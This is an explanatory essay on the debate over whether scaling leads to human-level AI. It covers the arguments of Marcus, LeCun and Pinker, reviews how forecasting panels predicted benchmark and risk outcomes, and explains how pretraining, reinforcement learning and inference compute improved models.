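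Marcus considered Sutton's history of AI almost correct about the past but a poor guide to the future, because beating older methods at some problems does not guarantee success at the rest. His counterexample was Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature that uses classical programming to learn a pattern from a single example. He doubted that any pure deep-learning system could match it.

### Falling short and slowing down

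Marcus made a cautious claim, that scaling alone will not produce AGI, and a bolder one, that deep learning might already be "approaching a point of diminishing returns". Either could be true without the other. Models might improve for decades and still never do some of the things people do, so steady progress after 2022 would count against the bolder claim but not against the cautious one.

Under a power law, scaling has diminishing returns even when it goes as predicted. If each doubling in size cuts the loss by 5%, a loss of 2.00 falls by 0.10 at the first doubling and by only about 0.06 at the tenth. Marcus, however, used "diminishing returns" to mean that some abilities had almost stopped improving. He pointed to DeepMind's research on Gopher, in which scaling faltered on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also pointed to a Google paper on its chatbot LaMDA,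 from which he concluded that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

These abilities mattered most to his argument. But DeepMind had trained Gopher on too little text for its size, as the company's Chinchilla results showed later that month. Some of Gopher's weaknesses may therefore reflect a poor use of compute rather than a limit to scaling.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Marcus that June in Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that for about ten years people had expected the gains from scaling to stop, and the gains had kept coming. He argued that GPT's errors so far were poor evidence that a GPT the size of a brain couldn't reason as well as one, though he did not insist that it could. This is a good reply to the bolder claim. It is weaker against the cautious one, because a method can improve for a long time before it reaches its limit. By May, Marcus was claiming only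 that "scaling hasn't worked yet".

### LeCun's case for learning from the world

On 17 May 2022, three days after de Freitas's thread, LeCun posted a numbered list of what he called obvious facts, which *Human Level AI* (2022) reproduces. He said there was no such thing as AGI, since even humans are specialised, and spoke of "human-level AI" instead. He considered scaling "necessary but not sufficient" because researchers still lacked some fundamental concepts. He said they didn't know how many were missing, so they couldn't predict how long human-level AI would take. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reports that he wanted machines to learn by observing the world, as babies do, and to predict the effects of their own actions.

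Part of LeCun's case was that language compresses knowledge and loses much of it. He made this argument that August in *AI and the limits of language*, written with Jacob Browning, a New York University researcher who works on the philosophy of AI. Reading a musical score, for example, is different from hearing the music or being able to play it, and words are poor at conveying an irregular shape or the movements of surfing. People understand one another because they already share much knowledge that is not in words. Browning and LeCun argue that a model that has only the words gets a shallow understanding of almost everything, like a student who uses jargon without knowing what it means.

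Browning and LeCun accept that this shallow understanding includes real skills, such as explaining a joke or solving a logic puzzle. They still conclude that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts.

They also made some claims that readers could check, writing that language models had an attention span of about a paragraph, could explain long division without being able to do it, and were easy to trick if the user was inconsistent every few minutes. The first claim was an exaggeration even then, since GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, at once. All three described faults of the systems of 2022, and correcting them would not by itself refute the argument about text. The main claim also covers only systems that learn from language alone, while de Freitas wanted more modalities and Gato already handled images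 and robot movements.

#### Planning with a world model

LeCun's ideas about planning answer de Freitas more directly. LeCun (2022) set them out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a June 2022 position paper on how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals. His design centres on a world model, which Meta described as a kind of simulator of the part of the world that matters for the task. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of notes based on lectures LeCun gave in July 2022, explains how the parts of the design fit together.

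1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a series of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores those states. The designers fix one part of it, which plays the role of pain or hunger, while another part learns to predict future costs.
5. The actor revises its proposal to lower the total cost, and only then does the machine act.

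In symbols, with M for the world model, C for the cost and T for the number of steps ahead:

next state = M(current state, action)

total cost = C(state 1) + C(state 2) + … + C(state T)

Suppose a robot has to reach past a glass. If the world model predicts that a fast reach will knock the glass over, that plan has a high cost, and the actor can switch to a slower reach before anything breaks. A robot that learns only by trial and reward might have to break many glasses before it learns to slow down. Every module in LeCun's design is differentiable, so the machine can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the total cost and improve the plan bit by bit, much as training improves a network.

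Training the world model is the hard part. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A network trained to make a single prediction instead tends towards a blurred average of the possible frames. LeCun proposed predicting a summary of the next frame rather than its pixels. The system condenses the present frame and the next one into summaries, predicts the second summary from the first, and measures its error as the distance between the predicted and actual summaries. It can then ignore details that are unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Training must also prevent the system from giving every frame the same summary, because its error would then be zero even though the summaries contained no information about the frames.

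Gato's training never required it to predict the consequences of an action, so LeCun had identified a specific gap. His criticism did not show that a larger network would need his design, which was still a proposal in 2022.

### Where Marcus and LeCun disagreed

LeCun and Marcus agreed that current methods lacked common sense and reliable reasoning, but they disagreed about the remedy. In *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, Marcus (2022) complained that LeCun was repeating points from a 2018 paper that LeCun had called "mostly wrong" at the time.

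LeCun wanted every part of a system to learn by gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. Dawid and LeCun point out that logical reasoning is not differentiable. A rule's answer stays the same until it flips from true to false, so a small change in a parameter usually has no effect on the error, and the gradient doesn't show how to adjust it. In his May posts, LeCun attributed the belief that symbols are necessary to "a few others", which O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* takes as an allusion to Marcus.

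LeCun's essay with Browning also counts against Marcus's programme. Browning and LeCun trace early symbolic AI to the mistaken idea that all knowledge consists of sentences, so a database of facts would have the same gaps as a language model. Marcus argues in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* that a world model must contain explicit, structured knowledge of things like time, space and causality, which a program can look up directly.

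Future systems could therefore support LeCun's view and refute Marcus's, or the reverse. A neural network with no symbolic component that reached human-level ability after learning from video would fit LeCun's view and refute Marcus's. A larger version of GPT-3 that reached human-level ability on text alone would refute both.

### Pinker and Aaronson on general intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose 1988 criticisms Marcus had cited, doubted that general intelligence was a meaningful goal. He debated this in June 2022 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. Aaronson published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

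Pinker separated the question of whether people think as GPT-3 does from the question of whether scaling is a good way to build AI. On the first, he noted that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech (which implies about 95 words a minute, day and night), while children speak fairly well after three years. GPT-3's actual training text was shorter, but would still take thousands of years to hear. The comparison shows that GPT-3 does not learn as children do, but not that its method fails as engineering. Pinker himself observed that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently.

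Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found, because he thought training on vast amounts of text could at best make up for not having a world model. He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By that definition, there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets", not superintelligence.

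Aaronson replied with a thought experiment about an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. If sped-up copies of other great thinkers joined it, they would soon dominate intellectual life, which Aaronson thought was enough to call them superintelligent. He admitted that nobody knew whether scaling language models could produce such a system.

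Pinker answered that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra element in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can handle theories with only about ten more elements, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Aaronson objected that his imaginary Einstein had the real one's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed. Pinker's other reply, which is harder to dismiss, was that scientists would still have to wait for experiments, so speeding up their thinking a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much.

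In July, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, arguing that anyone would recognise them but that this doesn't make them physically possible. Aaronson (2022), in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, pointed out that this was a different objection from saying the idea made no sense. He added that the width of the birth canal and the energy available had limited the evolution of the human brain, so there was little reason to think it was close to the physical maximum. Aaronson made the stronger argument, but the possibility of superintelligence is not evidence that larger language models will produce it.

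### How many researchers believed in scaling

Marcus called scaling the predominant idea in the field, while Gwern considered it a minority view. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, during the argument about Gato. It asked them about a strong version of the idea, that larger versions of existing techniques, with the data and computation that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP.

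Only 17% of those who took a side agreed. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would, the largest error on any question in the survey. They also guessed that 58% would say the field focused too much on scale, but 72% did.

Researchers themselves thought the strong scaling view was far more popular than it was, which helps explain how Marcus and Gwern could see the same field so differently. Marcus had also qualified his description by referring to researchers "currently in power", and the survey is a poor guide to them, since 73% of respondents worked in academia and only 22% in industry. The 327 valid responses came from about 5% of those eligible, with too many from the United States and probably too many from Twitter users. Still, the bias would have to be very large for a view held by 17% of respondents to be the majority view in the field.

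Respondents who rejected the strong view did not necessarily agree with Marcus. About half (51%) thought important problems would require structure designed by experts, such as symbolic systems, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Together, these answers are closest to LeCun's position that scaling helped but was not enough.

### What the two sceptics have said since

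Both men think later events have supported them. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, published in February, Marcus (2025) wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after investment of roughly half a trillion dollars. This was correct as of early 2025, but three years without AGI can't show that a method will never reach it. In September he made a similar argument about OpenAI's GPT-5 in *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking* (Marcus, 2025), contrasting the model with the expectations OpenAI had raised. Much of his argument now depends on the word "pure", since he and his critics disagree about whether today's systems count as hybrids.

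LeCun has not softened his view. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that AI was nowhere near human level, and that any house cat can plan complex actions. In May 2025, he said that just scaling up large language models (LLMs) would not lead to human-level AI (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). According to The Decoder, he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta and planned to pursue his approach at a new company. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him as saying that LLMs are "just never going to get there" on common sense and planning. In 2022, his unqualified "never" applied to systems trained on language alone. His claim now covers more kinds of system, because many models that people now call LLMs also learn from images and by reinforcement.

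In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus presents LeCun's move as a conversion, calling it an astonishing development and a vindication. But in his other post on LeCun's company, he predicts that it will probably fail, partly because LeCun still resists symbolic AI. LeCun's own words suggest continuity in his approach. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), a published conversation, he describes the planning method he proposed in 2022, which trains neural networks to predict what a system will do and then uses them to work out which actions would bring about a desired result.

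Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports that scaling still works very well and that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop. It also lists Ilya Sutskever, whom de Freitas had cited in support, among the leading figures who now doubt that scaling is enough.

### The sceptics' claims in checkable form

Some of the sceptics' predictions named particular tasks. Marcus bet on five tasks that he thought AI would not manage by 2029, and LeCun said that no model could learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Their more general claims appear below, along with two from the debate and the survey.

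| Claim | Made by | Deadline | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single approach, including deep learning, will be enough for AGI | Marcus | None | AGI from a neural network with no separate symbolic component would refute it |
| Deep learning may already be near diminishing returns | Marcus | Early 2022 | Scores of later, larger models on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense |
| Human-level AI needs new fundamental concepts as well as scale | LeCun | None | Human-level AI from larger versions of 2022 methods would refute it |
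| A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence | Browning and LeCun | None | A text-only system with human-level abilities would refute it |
| Larger GPT models will probably keep making the blunders Marcus and Davis found | Pinker | None | The same kinds of test on later models |
| At least one of the five most-cited NLP systems will draw clearly on the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science | 61% of respondents to Michael and colleagues | 2030 | Citation counts and the systems' designs |

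## The view from trend lines and forecasting panels

De Freitas set no date for AGI, and LeCun thought nobody could. A third group made numerical forecasts by extending measured trends and asking many people for probabilities. These forecasters did not try to settle whether large networks understood anything. Their predictions from 2021 and 2022 are the easiest of the period to check, and most of those on language and mathematics were too low.

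### The case for extrapolation

The other two views were of little use for predicting the near future. Even if Marcus was right that deep learning lacked something essential, or Gwern was right that good prediction requires understanding, nobody could work out from this whether the best model would score 60% or 85% on an exam the following summer. A trend line gives a number without settling who is right, because past scores already reflect whatever has been driving progress. It goes wrong when those causes change, for instance when developers run out of data or find a better method.

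Forecasters also find out when they are wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that nobody can be calibrated on AGI directly, so evidence of accuracy has to come from smaller questions that resolve sooner. (A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of their 10% forecasts comes true.) According to the review, a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015 showed that careful record-keeping can identify people and methods that do much better than a simple baseline. People with such a record are called superforecasters.

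Forecasting panels ask many people because their errors partly cancel. Suppose three forecasters expect scores of 50%, 70% and 90%, and the result is 72%. They miss by 14 points on average, but the average of their forecasts is 70%, which misses by only two. Errors cancel only if some forecasts are too high and others too low. If the three expect 10%, 12% and 16% and the result is 50%, averaging doesn't help because all the forecasts are too low.

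### The 2021 forecasts

The first big test came close to the second case. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's progress on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

The two benchmarks that mattered most were MMLU and MATH. MMLU, on which Chinchilla set its record, takes its questions from sources such as practice tests for university admission. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group helped create, consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A model has to produce the answer itself, so guessing is of little use. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, while the best model scored about 7% when the benchmark was released.

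Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts with the best results by 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, recognising images altered to fool a network | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given probability distributions as well as single numbers, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails. The miss on MATH was so large partly because Google happened to publish the record-setting model, Minerva, on the day the question closed. Had Google waited a day, the best score would have been about 7% and the panel would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the panel had forecast a score of just over 50% for June 2025, and a one-day difference in timing can't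 explain why Minerva reached that level three years early.

Steinhardt's own expectations had been no more accurate. In 2021 he thought the panel's forecasts for MATH were too high, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers expected even less progress than he did.

The forecasters' errors may partly reflect carelessness or the limit Hypermind placed on how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that without the limit there was a 40% chance his range for MMLU would have included the result, but that the MATH result would still very probably have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 MATH scores without such a limit. Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

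### How Steinhardt forecast 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt recorded his own expectations in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, which describes a one-hour exercise where he and his research group used several approaches to forecast performance on MATH.

They began with the trend. The best score had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or 2.9 points a month by Steinhardt's reckoning. (The interval was nearly 16 months, so 2.7 is closer, but this hardly changes the answer.) Another year at that rate would give:

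50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%

No straight line can continue for long on a test with a maximum of 100%, and this one would pass 100% before the end of 2023. On other benchmarks the group saw large early gains and then slower ones, so Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier speed:

50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9 = 71.2%

They then listed ways to improve Minerva. Minerva already wrote many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer, which had added almost 17 points. Even a smaller version produced a correct solution among 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems, so a better way of choosing the answer might easily add eight more points. Further training on mathematical text, a better-trained base model and better prompts might each add a few. Steinhardt's middle estimate for the total was 21 points, which again gives about 71%.

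Steinhardt also considered the chance that nobody would publish anything better. He counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers on mathematical reasoning he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of neither, but he settled on 12% because a slow year for one kind of paper would probably be slow for the other, and developers might not test a new model on MATH at all.

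Finally, he raised his median to 73%, closer to the 74% on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. His finished forecast for June 2023 looked like this.

| Percentile | MATH score |
|---|---|
| 10th | 55% |
| 33rd | 66% |
| 50th | 73% |
| 80th | 84% |
| 90th | 90% |

He gave a 33% chance that the best score would be no higher than his 33rd percentile. The best eligible score was 69.6%, about halfway between his 33rd and 50th percentiles, which puts it at about his 41st. For MMLU, his median was 82% and his 75th percentile was 89%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile.

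The 66th percentile is not a better result than the 41st. A well-calibrated forecaster's results should spread evenly over the whole range, with half of them between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Two such results would both fall in that middle half about one time in four, so Steinhardt's two are compatible with good calibration but are far too few to prove it. Percentiles also do not measure precision. Someone who considered every score from 0 to 100% equally likely would have landed at about the 70th and 86th percentiles, which are reasonable results, even though that forecast contains no information. Steinhardt's forecasts were more useful because they were much narrower.

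A year later, Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, checked his reasoning as well as his numbers. He had named most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text too. The team that set the record had also scored roughly ten points higher with a method that the rules excluded because of the data it used. Counting that result would have moved MATH from the 41st percentile of his forecast to somewhere in the 60s. Steinhardt judged his own forecast, an arrangement he had called "a bit sketchy", but the forecast would have done well under either ruling.

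He ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with himself. Hypermind's forecasters came last, although they had an extra month of information and could read his published forecast. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, even though combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74%.

Metaculus forecasters were less accurate over longer horizons. In July 2022 their median forecast for the best accuracy on the MATH dataset was 83% in mid-2024 and 88% in mid-2025. The question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, so the best model had passed 88% at least six months earlier than forecast.

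### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger test, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The questions covered AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and ranged from events in the next two or three years to human extinction by 2100. The organisers wanted to learn whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether accuracy about the near future was correlated with any particular view of the distant future.

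The tournament had four stages, in which participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so on the long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. That is a workable incentive to think carefully, but skill at predicting opinions may not carry over to predicting extinction.

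Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would converge on good predictions, but they didn't converge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median expert on AI gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

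Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. They report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Participants gave more mundane reasons, saying that discussion took place in written comments, replies could take more than a week, and many people lost interest. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their opinions. The experts were also not a random sample to begin with. 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

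#### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
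| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, who must write full proofs. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, less than three years after the tournament's superforecasters had put the odds against this at more than 40 to 1. The experts gave it a better chance but also considered it unlikely.

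By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true amount was 0.01 million. So the forecasters did not underestimate every new technology, and assuming faster progress everywhere would not have fixed their forecasts.

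The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

Individual forecasters did not, however, beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. But the questions favoured both rules, since many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH, where in 2021 it would have given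 about 7% for every later year.

The tournament's other main question was whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their beliefs about long-run risk. There was almost no correlation for any of the risks the institute examined. This may be partly because participants' accuracy varied so little, since small differences measured on 38 questions contain a lot of luck. For now, people who plan for AI safety have no simple way to choose between the experts' higher risk estimates and the superforecasters' lower ones.

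### Why the AI forecasts were too low

When the Hypermind panel forecast scores on MATH, few models had attempted the test and all of them had done badly. Their low scores were weak evidence that the test would stay hard. A reader of Steinhardt's first review gave the example of LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. A forecaster who had collected such cases would have kept a low median for MATH but given a jump in scores a much higher probability.

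"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported a different kind of trend, in which accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. It concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as scale, and this was largely right. Minerva's largest version had almost nine times as many parameters as the next one down, but scored only seven points higher. Much of Minerva's success came from training on mathematical text, writing out its reasoning and voting among many answers. The trend in scale may have been sound, but the forecasts still failed because researchers found several inexpensive improvements within 16 months.

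Superforecasters also seem to have been hampered by having fewer comparable past cases to draw on in AI than in politics and economics, where they had developed most of their skill. Some took the recent gains for another round of the hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. Their first forecasts in the tournament put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt thinks this was because they missed Minerva, which appeared close to the deadline. They raised their forecasts in later rounds, but not by enough.

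Machine-learning experts also misjudged the pace of progress. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, described in 2023 a survey from mid-2022 in which experts expected AI to take years to write a good essay for a high-school history class. ChatGPT could do it within months. The errors in the survey's 2016 round were more mixed, as language advanced faster than the experts expected but robotics and game-playing advanced more slowly.

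Both groups in the tournament also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence predicted that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. The experts lowered their initial estimates, which were much higher, after discussion with the superforecasters, so the persuasion that the tournament was designed to encourage seems to have made their forecasts on this question less accurate. Anyone who expects little spending will also expect less progress from scaling, even if their scaling law is exactly right.

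### How far 38 questions can go

One surprise in a set of 38 questions, only some of them about AI, proves little. If the questions were independent and each had a 2.3% chance of producing a surprise, the chance of at least one would be 59%.

Four misses in the same direction are harder to excuse. If the four AI outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they were not independent, because better language models raise scores on all of these tests at once. If the outcomes were instead as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. The true figures lie between these limits. Even the upper limit of 2.3% is low enough to conclude that the superforecasters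 had something wrong about AI, although a single mistake may explain all four misses.

For the same reason, the experts' lead on these questions only weakly supports their views on extinction. They expected faster progress and were also more worried, but only their expectation of faster progress has been tested. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

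### Newer panels

Forecasters have since become better at predicting benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, about a year ahead.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
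| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were mostly people early in their careers who followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were often close. The worst miss was on Cybench, where Epoch AI found that some had reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the trend. Those who expected human-level machines before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Despite its high expectations for AI, the group predicted only about half of the actual revenue, partly because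 its starting figure was out of date and partly because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked about the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

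## Whether more scale kept improving the models

Forecasters can extend a trend line without knowing what drives it, but supporters and critics of scaling disagreed about what made the models improve. The causes changed after 2022. At first, developers mainly pretrained larger models on more text. From about 2024 they added much more reinforcement learning, using problems whose answers a program can check. They also began to use far more inference compute, the computation a trained model performs when it answers.

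### Comparing models from different years

No single test works well for both a 2023 model and a 2026 one. If the test is hard enough for the newer model, the older one fails nearly everything, and if it suits the older model, the newer one gets almost full marks. The research group Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The index uses the values that best fit this formula to the known scores:

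expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a × (C − D) is 2, it should score 88%. Because some models were tested on several benchmarks, easy and hard benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. That scale is arbitrary, as Globaia explains beside its chart of the index. Epoch AI assigned 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points.

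### Larger models and more text

Meta's first LLaMA models, released in four sizes in February 2023, show the effect of larger-scale pretraining by itself because they share the same basic design and similar training text. The index scores below come from Epoch AI, and the compute figures are calculated with the 6 × N × D rule.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, relative to the smallest | Index |
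|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 1 | 96.0 |
| 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 1.9 | 99.9 |
| 33 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6.6 | 106.9 |
| 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 13 | 109.7 |

Thirteen times the compute added about 14 points, or roughly 12 points for each tenfold increase. That rate is approximate because the 90% range is 86 to 103 for the smallest model and 102 to 114 for the largest.

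The rate of improvement may have fallen in later models. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Going from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion raised the index score by 10 points, but going to 405 billion raised it by only 3.5 more. The score ranges for the two larger models overlap, and Meta used the largest model to improve the others after pretraining, so the true gain from size may have been bigger.

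### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text as its author would have, including any mistakes, while reinforcement learning can reward the model for correct answers. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason, but it published few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

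1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, reasoning in text before it gives an answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
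4. It then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If the model makes four attempts and one is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

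DeepSeek used this training alone to turn its V3 base model into an experimental version called R1-Zero. During training, the model's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its reasoning also grew much longer, although the training did not reward length.

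Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V3 at 133.1 and the finished R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for V3. Spending about 5% more therefore raised the score by nearly seven points. At LLaMA's rate, the same gain would take more than three times the pretraining compute. Neither cost includes earlier experiments, and R1 also uses many more tokens per answer. The first gains from a new method are often the cheapest, so the next seven points may cost more.

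### More computation for each answer

Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before giving a 100-token answer does about 100 times as much work as one that answers immediately. Developers can also sample many answers and take the most common one, as Google did with Minerva. If each answer has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time, but this method doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

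OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt at each, and 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers. It reached 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts, although that result reflects a better way of choosing as well as more attempts.

These gains require rapidly increasing amounts of compute. The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out in November 2024 that OpenAI had drawn its chart of o1's performance against compute on a logarithmic axis and had left off the actual amounts. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. The newsletter also quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, saying that 20 seconds of thought had helped a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

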